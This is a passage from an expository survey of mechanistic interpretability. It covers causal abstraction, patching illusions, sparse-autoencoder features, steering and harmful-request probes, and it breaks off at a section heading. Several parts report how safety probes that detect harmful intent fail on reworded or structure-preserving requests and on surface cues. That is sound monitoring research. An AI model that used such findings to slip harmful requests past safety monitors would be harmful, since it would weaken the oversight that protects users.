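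An intervention can show that a component is sufficient for a behaviour without showing that it is necessary or unique. If patching a component makes a model refuse, the change was sufficient in the cases tested, but changes to other components might have been sufficient too. Removing the component tests whether it was necessary for the refusal, though another route can partly take over. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku still included a safety notice after researchers suppressed its harmful-request features. A direction used for steering may also control a behaviour even though it mixes several concepts or acts through a route that the model does not normally use.

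Joshi and colleagues checked how carefully researchers word such claims. In their pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half could be read as stronger than the evidence for them. These claims often described a patching result with a word such as "encodes", or called a group of components "the" circuit for a behaviour. The estimate of half is rough because it depends on how one reads such words. Joshi and colleagues blame the field's unsettled vocabulary more than unreliable findings.

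### Three detectors and one unit

A toy example shows why many interventions cannot distinguish a shared property from a list. Suppose three detectors, d₁, d₂ and d₃, feed a unit h, and each is either active (1) or inactive (0). The unit is active when at least one detector is, and the model refuses when the unit is active:

h = 1 if d₁ = 1 or d₂ = 1 or d₃ = 1

the model refuses if h = 1

We can build two networks with this wiring. In the list network, d₁ responds to anything about weapons, d₂ to anything about fraud and d₃ to anything about poisoning. In the harm network, d₁ responds to requests for help in doing harm that are phrased as questions, d₂ to those phrased as instructions and d₃ to those that are part of a story. If every such request takes one of these forms, h in the harm network is active on all of them and on nothing else.

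Each detector behaves identically in the two networks if the test prompts include only questions about making weapons, instructions to commit fraud, stories that ask for poisoning methods, and some harmless recipes.

Interventions on h do not distinguish the two networks. If we set h to 0 on a weapons request, both networks answer it. If we set h to 1 on a soup recipe, or copy in its value from a fraud request, both refuse. The output depends only on the value of h, so once we set h, it doesn't matter what would otherwise have determined its value.

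Interventions on the detectors also fail to distinguish the two networks. If we remove d₁ on a weapons question, h becomes inactive in both, and if we switch on d₂ during a recipe, h becomes active in both. These experiments show that h combines its inputs with "or", but the cases may still share a property, as with the separate routes for left-facing and right-facing dogs. Researchers ran an experiment of this kind when they switched on a "make a bomb" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It showed that one feature activates others, but it did not establish what all the inputs to those features share.

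To tell the networks apart, we have to change the request and measure h. We can start with the instruction "Forge a reference from my landlord", which activates d₂ in both networks, and change one aspect at a time:

| What changes | New request | h in the list network | h in the harm network |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aim | Check whether this reference from my landlord is forged. | active | inactive |
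| The subject | Tell me how to flood my landlord's flat without being caught. | inactive | active |
| The form | How do I forge a reference from my landlord? | active, through d₂ | active, through d₁ |

Changing the aim or the subject immediately distinguishes the two networks. Changing the form leaves h active in both, but shows what the detectors respond to.

Changing the request tests what activates h. In a real model, we would also need to test whether the refusal depends on h. Even if h is active when the model refuses the flooding request, something else might have caused the refusal, so we would set h to 0 and see whether the model then answers.

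It is hard to change only one aspect of a text. The flooding request differs from the forgery request in vocabulary as well as subject, so a unit might respond to the phrase "without being caught". A longer list that includes damage to property would also fit the result.

### Causal abstraction

Researchers can also test a hypothesis about a whole computation rather than a single unit. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a task from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the same relation holds within each pair, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. A simple algorithm solves this with two intermediate variables. B₁ is 1 if the objects in the first pair match and 0 if they differ, B₂ is defined the same way for the second pair, and the answer is "yes" when B₁ = B₂.

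Suppose a network solves the task and we think that some part of its activation carries B₂. We can choose two inputs and swap that part:

| Input | B₁ | B₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A circle and a square, then two stars | 0 | 1 | no |
| Two circles, then a star and a moon | 1 | 0 | no |
| The first input, with B₂ taken from the second | 0 | 0 | yes |

If the network follows the algorithm, it should answer "yes" after the swap, even though it answered "no" to each original input. Swapping a part that only carried the final answer would have left the answer at "no".

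The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network when such predictions always hold. More precisely, there must be a translation τ from states of the network L to states of the algorithm H, and a translation ω from interventions on L to interventions on H, such that

τ(L run with intervention i) = H run with intervention ω(i)

for every intervention i that ω covers. We can therefore intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm, and end up in the same place.

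One variable may correspond to several neurons. In a small network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, one neuron computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and another computes max(0, x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ are the first two inputs. Both neurons are 0 if the inputs match, and exactly one is positive if they differ, so the variable "the first pair match" corresponds to the two neurons having equal values. In an earlier experiment on this task with a trained network, researchers found no group of neurons that matched the algorithm's variables, but they found a match after rotating the activation space, which replaces the neurons with directions that mix them.

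Geiger and colleagues use causal abstraction to answer an old philosophical question about what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. Early accounts required only that the system's sequence of states could be mapped onto the computation's. Hilary Putnam and John Searle objected that such mappings are so easy to find that almost any system would count as carrying out almost any computation. David Chalmers replied that the system's parts must also have causal relations that match the structure of the computation, a requirement that causal abstraction makes precise.

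They then argue that computational explanation is a kind of causal explanation. When we say that a child solves the task by comparing two relations, we imply what would happen if the child took the second pair to be different. Causal abstraction makes these implications true of the system and identifies what we would have to change in it. Some philosophers deny that computational explanation is causal explanation.

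Geiger and colleagues adopt the view that an internal state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information in the task, and the state can misrepresent the property. Probes test the first of these conditions, and interventions test the second.

It is harder to establish that a feature can misrepresent its input. Suppose a network treats a particular pair of different objects as a match. We might say that the part carrying B₂ has misrepresented the pair, but we could also define a new variable that equals B₂ everywhere except on that pair and fits the network perfectly. The same choice arises for the feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that was strongly active on a question about *The Anarchist Cookbook*. It may be a harmful-request feature that was active by mistake, or a feature for "harmful requests or questions about that book" that was correctly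 active.

If accuracy were the only standard, we would always prefer the description with the added exception, so a list would always do at least as well as a shared property. Geiger and colleagues suggest two reasons to accept a slightly inaccurate description. The simpler algorithm may predict new cases better, and the larger system may tend to correct the odd response.

### Misleading matches

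Even a successful swap can be misleading. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how this can happen when researchers patch a direction instead of a whole component. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (a, b). The first, a, is 1 on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second, b, would cause a refusal if it were positive, but it is 0 on every prompt in the test.

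A researcher now patches along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The harmful request's activation, (1, 0), has a dot product of 1/√2 with v, and the harmless request's activation, (0, 0), has a dot product of 0. Copying the harmful request's value along v adds (1/√2) × v = (0.5, 0.5) to the harmless request's activation. This raises b to 0.5, so the model refuses. Because activity along v distinguishes harmful from harmless requests and patching it changes refusal, v looks like a harmfulness feature that the model uses. But the patch causes refusal only by changing b, which does not track harm. The first coordinate does track harm, but changing it has no effect on refusal.

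Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion. They looked for additional evidence that would show when a patching result is faithful to the model, and did not conclude that researchers should stop patching directions. In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and others argued that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attributed the practical examples of the illusion to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their interventions.

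A more general problem concerns the alignment map, which translates between network and algorithm by redescribing the activations before a swap. Most earlier work allowed only linear maps, such as rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that gives the same outputs.

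One of the assumptions, that every input produces a different activation, helps explain why. A flexible enough map can then send each activation to whatever value the algorithm's variable should have on that input. The map itself carries out the algorithm, like a huge lookup table with one entry per input, and the network contributes little more than a distinct activation for each input.

Their experiments suggest that the problem is practical as well. One task used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the next word should be "Mary". With non-linear maps, untrained, randomly initialised language models matched an algorithm for this task on 100% of swaps. On the task with two pairs of objects, randomly initialised networks matched on over 80%. Simpler maps were enough for models later in training, so the simplicity of a successful map may be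 evidence. But Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Allowing only linear maps avoids the trivial matches but may miss information that a network stores non-linearly.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and still call each of these matches an implementation, because the map in principle allows control of the network. However, they deny that every implementation is a good explanation. An implementation explains one fixed set of inputs and outputs about as well as we could want, but we usually also want to predict what the system will do with new inputs or after more training. For that, the variables need to correspond to something the network uses to handle new cases. They think this requirement partly justifies the preference for linear maps. They know of no pretrained large language model that carries a causal variable in a non-linear form,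 though researchers have found such forms in small networks.

### What removal and steering have achieved

Marks and colleagues removed features to correct a classifier that had learned the wrong property. They trained it to distinguish professors from nurses using short biographies, but all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so it could succeed by detecting gender. The classifier took its input from Pythia-70M, a very small open language model. They found the 67 sparse-autoencoder features that mattered most to its decisions, looked at what activated each one, and judged 55 irrelevant to profession. They set those 55 to zero, then retrained the classifier's final layer on the same biased data.

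They tested each version on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Since a classifier that ignores gender should agree with it only half the time, the ideal figure in the middle column is 50%:

| Classifier | Correct about profession | Agrees with gender | Correct on the worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% |
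| Irrelevant features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Irrelevant features removed, final layer retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

In the larger model Gemma-2-2B, removing the features reduced agreement with gender from 81.9% to 51.5%. Accuracy on profession reached only 76.0%, but rose to 95.0% after the researchers retrained the final layer.

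This is strong evidence that the labels were useful. The researchers chose the features by interpreting them, without any labelled examples of male nurses or female professors, and their choices correctly predicted how the classifier would treat such people. But the evidence concerns the 55 features as a group. Any one of them might respond to a few unconnected feminine words, and removing the group could still have had the same effect.

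Tracing the features behind a behaviour can also reveal that it has several sources. Marks and colleagues automatically sorted many of Pythia-70M's predictions into clusters, some of which seemed to represent a single mechanism. One of these contained predictions of the next item in a sequence, such as "4" after "Step 1", "Step 2" and "Step 3". The model produced these predictions partly with features for succession in general and partly with features that recognise a repeated pattern and copy from it. Another cluster, which contained predictions of "to" before a verb, also combined two mechanisms.

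It also helps to compare sparse-autoencoder latents with features that researchers build for a known task. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did this for sentences like the one about Mary and John, using GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Each sentence has three relevant attributes: the name that should come next, the repeated name, and which of them appears first. They computed a direction for each value of each attribute by averaging. For example,

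u(next name is Mary) = average activation when the next name is Mary − average activation over all sentences

In one experiment, researchers tried to change "Mary" to "Alice" inside a model by subtracting the direction for "Mary" and adding the direction for "Alice". They counted the edit as accurate if the model then predicted the same word as it did when they patched in the activation from a sentence containing "Alice".

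Standard sparse autoencoders trained on these sentences reconstructed the activations well enough for the model to do the task, but they were much worse than the supervised directions for making edits. Two newer designs, gated and top-K autoencoders, were competitive with the supervised directions, especially when the researchers could choose latents by how well they worked for each edit rather than by their interpretations. Autoencoders trained on general text did worse at both reconstruction and editing.

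Makelov and colleagues also point out that a list could pass the editing test. An autoencoder with about 100,000 latents could have one for each combination of the three attributes. Swapping one latent for another would then produce a perfect edit, but only by replacing everything about the sentence at once. They therefore measured how much of the original activation each edit removed. Their check on interpretations is more lenient about lists, because they scored a description of a latent by how well it matched the sentences that activated it and allowed descriptions that joined several values with "or". A latent for "the next name is Mary or John" could therefore get a high score.

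Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of controlling a model on a larger scale. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, from the labels of an existing set of sparse autoencoders. In the steering test, each method had to make the model bring a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to unrelated instructions. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (r) and fluency (f), and the overall score was the harmonic mean:

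3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

An answer scored 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score 0. A method therefore could not do well by making the model repeat the concept endlessly.

Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a direction computed as the difference between two averages, both in this test and in a second one, which measured how well each method detected whether a text contained the concept. The second test included difficult negative examples, in which a related word appeared in a different sense, so it examined what activates a feature as well as what the feature does.

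In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) dispute part of this result. When they selected and labelled latents with supervision, sparse autoencoders nearly matched LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains few parameters, on the same steering test. Poor labels or a poor choice of latents may therefore have caused some of the earlier failures. But the need for supervision weakens the claim that autoencoders can find usable features without it.

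Successful steering is weak evidence that a feature is the model's own representation of a concept. A written instruction controlled the models better than any internal direction did, yet the instruction is not part of how they normally represent the Golden Gate Bridge. The benchmark provides better evidence about whether a latent's label is correct. If increasing a latent doesn't bring the labelled concept into the model's answers, either the label is wrong or the latent doesn't influence answers in the expected way.

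### Six levels of claim

The experiments above support claims of different kinds, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, distinguish six levels. We can apply them to a proposed "harmful request" feature:

| Level | Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | The activations contain some information about whether a request is harmful. | A decoder that uses the activations predicts harmfulness better than one that does not. |
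| Accessibility | A certain type of decoder can read harmfulness accurately. | The decoder's error stays below a stated limit. |
| Identification | Researchers have found the direction that represents harmfulness. | The method recovers the direction itself, apart from its sign and scale. |
| Functional substitution | A reconstruction from the features can replace the original activation. | The model behaves the same after the replacement. |
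| Causal deployment | The model uses the feature in the way proposed. | Removing or steering the feature changes behaviour through the proposed pathway. |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | The account describes how the network computes its output. | The account predicts the results of interventions that researchers did not use to build it. |

How accessible a feature is depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues give an example in which two features share one dimension. The features f₁ and f₂ are each independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the activation is h = f₁ − f₂. The best linear decoder recovers only half the variance of f₁, however rare the features are. The function max(0, h) gives the right value of f₁ unless both features are active, and recovers 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, or about 95% when p is 0.05. A linear probe could therefore do poorly on information that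 a slightly more complex decoder recovers almost perfectly.

A claim at one level does not necessarily imply the claims at earlier levels. A decoder can read a property accurately even if researchers cannot identify a unique direction for it. A reconstruction can preserve the model's behaviour without reproducing its computation. Makelov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders that reconstructed activations well but were poor at editing, which shows success at functional substitution without comparable success at control. The removal experiment on biographies provides evidence of causal deployment, and its successful predictions about unfamiliar groups are a step towards mechanistic faithfulness.

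A unit that only combines three subject detectors could pass the first five levels if the test prompts covered only weapons, fraud, poisoning and ordinary recipes. On those prompts, we could read harmfulness from the unit, identify its direction, substitute its reconstructed value, and change the model's refusals by intervening on it. The unit would fail at the sixth level, where the label "harmful request" also commits us to predictions about other requests, such as the ones about checking a reference and flooding a flat.

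## How can one tell whether a feature extends to new cases?

The most direct way to test whether the label "harmful request" holds for new requests is to leave some kinds of harm out of the search for a feature, then check whether the feature is active on requests involving them. This tests whether its activity is projectible, in Goodman's sense, from the kinds of harm examined to the others.

### Keeping some kinds of harm back

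The numbers in this example are invented. Researchers collect requests for eight kinds of harm. They use the requests about weapons, fraud, poisoning, arson, hacking and drug-making to find a unit that is active on harmful requests but inactive on requests for recipes and holiday plans. They save the requests about stalking and blackmail to test the unit on new kinds of harm. They also write harmless requests that are worded like harmful ones. "How do I check whether someone has hacked my phone without my noticing?" resembles a hacking request, and "How can I find out when my wife gets home without her suspecting a surprise party?" resembles a stalking request.

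The unit might track harm, or it might combine six subject detectors. It might also respond to a surface cue, a superficial pattern that happens to accompany harm in the researchers' examples. Suppose the cue is wording about secrecy. The table gives the share of requests on which the unit would be active:

| Requests | Tracks harm | Combines six subjects | Responds to secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
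| The six kinds of harm used in the search | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Stalking and blackmail | 85% | 5% | 90% |
| Harmless requests worded like the six kinds | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Harmless requests worded like stalking and blackmail | 10% | 5% | 90% |

If the unit is active on stalking and blackmail, that is strong evidence against the list of six subjects but not against the secrecy cue. Suppose the three readings start out equally probable, and the probability of this result is 0.8 if the unit tracks harm, 0.8 if it responds to secrecy and 0.1 if it combines six subjects. After the result, the readings have probabilities of 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. The unit probably responds to something the subjects have in common, but that is as likely to be secrecy as harm.

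The harmless requests help distinguish harm from secrecy. Suppose the unit stays inactive on most of them. This result has a probability of 0.8 if the unit tracks harm and 0.1 if it tracks either secrecy or the six subjects. The probability that it tracks harm then rises to 0.88, with 0.11 for secrecy and 0.01 for the six subjects. A cue the researchers did not consider could still explain both results.

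Leaving a kind of harm out of the search also does not remove it from the network's training. The model has probably read about stalking and blackmail, and its developers may have trained it to refuse requests for both. The unit could then combine eight separate detectors and still pass the test easily. To rule this out, researchers would need a kind of harm that the model never learned to refuse. They can arrange that in a small network they train themselves, but they can hardly do so in a commercial model whose training data they cannot see.

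A probe is different because the researchers choose all of its training examples. If a probe trained on six kinds also detects the other two, all eight must have something in common in the model's activations, though it might only be that the model is about to refuse.

### What a probe can memorise

A probe can also do well by memorising its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They worked with ELMo, an early language model, and trained probes to read a word's part of speech from its activations. They then gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. These random tags follow no grammatical rule, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real and random tags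 its selectivity:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large network's accuracy is weaker evidence because it could learn nearly any assignment of tags. Selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent grammar better. Linear probes on ELMo's second layer were slightly less accurate than those on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but had higher selectivity, at 31.4. Probes on the first layer may be more accurate only because that layer makes individual words easier to recognise.

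A similar control for harmful requests would give each subject a random label, so that weapons and arson might count as "harmful" while fraud and poisoning count as "harmless". If a probe learns these labels as easily as the real ones, it can memorise a list of subjects, and its success with the real labels is poor evidence that the subjects share anything.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags comes only from the probe. Its prompting method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it would be the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The method may do well on random tags because activations carry the identity of each word, which makes even a random tag easier to look up.

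Researchers still use control tasks, and can design them to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe might do well by detecting position alone. In one control, the researchers shuffled the success labels among activations from the same position. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All 50 of the main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had learned more than position.

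### Harmful-intent probes on unfamiliar data

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared ordinary linear probes with probes built from sparse-autoencoder latents. They expected the latent-based probes to do better on unfamiliar data, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns than one that can use the whole activation.

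They trained the probes on activations from Gemma 2 9B, using harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset and ordinary requests from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. They wrapped some of the harmful requests in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They also turned harmful requests into harmless ones while keeping the alarming text, for example by asking how many words it contained. The test on unfamiliar data used other datasets, including harmless requests that models often refuse, along with two new jailbreaks and two new harmless tasks.

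The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. No single latent could fit even the training data. A probe using about 20 latents fit the training data and worked on new examples from the same sources, but it was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar data. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

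Some of the loss occurred because the autoencoder discarded information that mattered mainly for new cases. When the researchers trained a linear probe on its reconstructions instead of the original activations, AUROC fell by 0.0018 on familiar test data but by 0.048 on unfamiliar data.

Smith and colleagues considered several explanations. Harmful intent, as the datasets define it, may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The autoencoder may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them, and it may have represented accidental patterns just as well as meaningful ones. They guessed that several of these explanations were true.

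The linear probe's success does not show that the model has a single feature for harm either. If an activation is approximately a sum of latents, the score of a probe with direction w is

w · h(x) ≈ a₁(w · φ₁) + a₂(w · φ₂) + a₃(w · φ₃) + …

The probe can therefore add up evidence from separate latents for weapons, fraud, poisoning and many other subjects. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that it might capture such a mixture. They varied the sources and disguises of the requests but did not hold out whole kinds of harm, so the test is better evidence of whether the probe handles new wording than of whether it extends to new kinds of harm.

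Latents did help the researchers notice a fault in their data. One of the latents that best separated the two datasets seemed to respond to question marks. Alpaca contained questions, while the harmful requests were all instructions, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting the punctuation. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before running the tests. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simpler methods find such faults about as well, and that adding autoencoder probes to a set of ordinary ones does not consistently improve results.

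When such differences remain, a probe can fail on other datasets, as *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found. The paper's probes were over 98% accurate on new examples from the datasets used in training, but they recognised only between 0% and 43% of harmful requests from two other datasets. For example, a probe on Llama-3.1-70B, trained with harmful requests from ForbiddenQuestions, recognised only 0.5% of those in HarmBench. Guessing would get about half of them right, so the probe must have taken most of them for typical harmless requests. It may have done so because it had learned to associate harm with questions, whereas HarmBench consists of instructions.

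Wang and colleagues then tested the role of wording directly. They had a language model replace the harmful content of each request but keep the structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The correct label was now "harmless". A probe on Llama-3.1-8B classified 99.5% of the original AdvBench requests correctly, but only 20.6% of the altered ones. When they rephrased the altered requests without changing their meaning, accuracy rose to 96.0%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process. On familiar data, a classifier that only counted words and short phrases had done nearly as well as the probes.

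Wang and colleagues argued that performance should not fall so sharply if the model's activations encoded a stable notion of harmfulness. This doesn't follow, because a probe learns whatever best separates its training examples. If phrasing separates them perfectly, the probe can fit them without using harmfulness, even if the activations represent it clearly. Google DeepMind's probes probably did better partly because their training data included harmless requests with alarming text, though the two groups also read activations from different layers.

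Results from 2026 remain mixed. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) reports an AUROC above 0.9 for detecting harmful intent on both familiar and held-out data, but early layers alone gave about 0.9. Early layers have had little chance to combine information from different words, so some of this success may come from vocabulary.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compared probes with keyword matching for detecting harmful prompts. The probes clearly did better on prompts designed to defeat keywords, but much of their advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts. They also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. However, probes trained on base models kept about the same AUROC on two kinds of model derived from them, even where further training had rotated the safety direction by up to 35 degrees. The signal the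 probes detected was therefore stable across related models but only partly reflected harmfulness.

The probes also needed a new threshold for each dataset, which AUROC does not measure. Suppose a probe gives ordinary requests scores near 0, alarming but harmless requests scores near 3, and harmful requests scores near 5. It ranks every harmful request above every harmless one, so its AUROC is 1. But if the researchers choose a threshold of 2 using only ordinary and harmful requests, the probe will also flag the alarming but harmless ones.

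Similar difficulties arise in other tasks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) studied how to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and concluded that unfamiliar data remains a hard problem for probes and for language models used as classifiers. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) examined whether a model represents a question as answerable. Some sparse autoencoder latents worked well on one dataset but transferred unevenly to four others, and ordinary probes also varied widely in how well they transferred.

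*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that new combinations of familiar concepts can also cause failures. Suppose a network represents three concepts in two dimensions, with the directions φ₁ = (1, 0), φ₂ = (0, 1) and φ₃ = (−1, 0). If the training data contain only the first concept with the second, which gives (1, 1), and the second with the third, which gives (−1, 1), a probe can detect the first concept perfectly by checking whether the first number is positive. But when the first and third concepts occur together, their directions cancel to give (0, 0), and the probe misses the first concept. The failure comes from representing more concepts than the activation has dimensions, not from the probe having learned the wrong concept.

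### Labels that are too broad, too narrow or wrong

A feature can also extend to new cases that its label does not describe. Suppose a latent is active on requests for help making weapons of any kind. The label "weapons" is too broad, because it includes questions about museum swords, and "bomb-making" is too narrow. "Chemistry" is wrong, though it might look right if the examples a researcher happened to read were all about explosives.

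The usual way to check a label is to ask a language model to predict, from the label alone, which texts will activate the latent. This test rarely catches a label that is too broad if the texts that don't activate the latent are a random sample. Suppose a latent labelled "weapons" activates only on texts that ask how to make weapons, and one text in a thousand mentions weapons without asking this. The label is wrong about all of those texts, but it would usually pass, because the chance that 100 random texts include none of them is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open tools for labelling latents, makes the same criticism of random counterexamples. It suggests using texts that activate latents with similar directions, which a precise label should exclude.

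Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, also looked for harder counterexamples. They found that automatic labels tend to be too broad and fail to account for latents with several meanings, so they tested labels on sentences that don't activate the latent but are similar to ones that do. These tests exposed biases in existing methods. Replacing the single phrase with a structured description made of components, and revising it step by step, improved the quality of the labels.

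Describing a latent by its components makes it easier to notice when it responds to a list of different things. If the best description is "requests to make weapons, or forged documents, or poison", the latent may be a disjunctive feature, which a single phrase such as "harmful request" would have hidden. The components might still share something that the description leaves out.

A low score may mean that the labelling model missed a clear pattern, or that there was no pattern to find. Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that the standard procedure makes it hard to separate the quality of the label from the interpretability of the latent.

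The labels of supposed reasoning features have had similar problems. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, tested such features by inserting tokens into texts and using a language model to search for counterexamples. The conference version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, concludes that sparse methods can favour simple cues that occur alongside reasoning. For example, a latent might be active on words such as "therefore" and "wait", and should then be labelled as responding to those words rather than to reasoning.

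### Plausible labels for random networks

Even an accurate label doesn't show that the network learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Pythia models of several sizes, and of versions of them with random weights. A language model labeled 100 latents from each autoencoder. It then received texts with certain tokens marked and used the label to predict whether the marked tokens activated the latent.

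In many settings, the labels for the random networks scored about as well as those for the trained networks, especially in the larger models. Labels scored close to chance when the researchers gave each token a new random representation every time it appeared, so the method could still fail. A random network normally gives a token the same initial representation each time and passes traces of it to later layers. An autoencoder can therefore find a latent for the word "bridge" in a network that has learned nothing about bridges.

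Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each latent. In the trained models, latents in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens, while latents in the random networks each responded to little more than a single word. Activity on many different tokens is therefore better evidence of learning than a high label score, although a latent that only detects a long list of words would show it too.

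*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the reverse experiment, in which the language model was trained but parts of the autoencoder were random. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of causal editing, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. A good score may therefore reflect structure already present in the activations, and it does not show that the autoencoder has found the model's own units.

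### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known example of a feature that unites very different inputs comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024). They trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. One of the 34 million latents in their largest dictionary was most active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" tested whether the Golden Gate Bridge was reliably present in the text when a latent labelled with its name was active, which the paper called specificity, and whether changing the latent had a relevant effect on the model's behaviour. For specificity, another model, Claude 3 Opus, rated how well the label fitted about 1,000 texts that activated the latent. The label fitted all the strongly activating texts well, but the latent was also weakly active on other bridges, monuments and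 tourist attractions.

The latent was active on references to the bridge in several languages and on photographs of it. The photographs are an especially good test because the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text. A latent that responded only to certain English words would not be active on a photograph. However, the photographs were new only to the dictionary. Claude 3 Sonnet accepts images, so its training had presumably connected pictures of the bridge with the bridge's name.

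*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the label describes only the latent's strongest activity. The bridge is irrelevant to a typical text that activates the latent, according to Anthropic's own ratings. The label fits fewer than 10% of the latent's activations, judging by eye from the published graph. A detector that reported the bridge whenever the latent was active would therefore usually be wrong.

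A commenter on that post said that strong activations should count for more because removing weak ones has less effect on the model's predictions. Suppose a latent has a strength of 1 on each of 90 unrelated texts and 50 on each of 10 texts about the bridge. The label fits 10% of the texts but 85% of the total activity (500 of 590 units). Both figures are correct, so a claim about what the latent represents needs to state which activation strengths it covers.

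Beckmann and Queloz use the example to argue that language models can have something like concepts. In their terms, the latent is both sensitive and specific to the bridge, so they see it as a single internal unit that connects many descriptions and images of the same thing. They also mention a feature for eyes that is active on quite different representations of them, namely written descriptions in several languages, the colon in the text face ":)", and computer code that draws eyes.

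A sceptic might answer that even a specific correlate isn't a representation, because a model that compresses its training text efficiently will have internal variables that correlate with things in the world, whether or not they are about anything. Beckmann and Queloz reply that the latent also affects behaviour. When researchers held its activation at ten times its normal maximum, Claude answered a question about its physical form by claiming to be the bridge. Training also selects internal states for their effects. On some theories, this gives a state the function of representing something, so the model can apply it wrongly.

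Like other steering results, Claude's answer is weak evidence about what the model relies on in normal use. Removing the latent while the model answers ordinary questions about the bridge would be a better test.

The Golden Gate Bridge example is also easier than "harmful request", because everything that refers to the bridge has one object in common, while requests about weapons, fraud and stalking involve different objects and actions. Templeton and colleagues chose their four main examples for their straightforward interpretations and did not present them as typical. Beckmann and Queloz claim only a functional similarity with human concepts. They also hold that unifying features coexist with memorised fragments and shallow rules of thumb, so a model with a general feature may still handle a particular prompt without it.

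## Do different methods find the same features?

The Golden Gate Bridge latent came from a dictionary that one group trained on one layer of one model. If the feature belongs to the model, other dictionaries for the same layer should contain it too. Otherwise, whether its cases share a property may also depend on the dictionary. Researchers once hoped that a large enough sparse autoencoder would find a model's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call such a set of units canonical, meaning that it has no equally good alternative, leaves nothing out, and contains only units that cannot be broken into smaller ones.

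### Splitting

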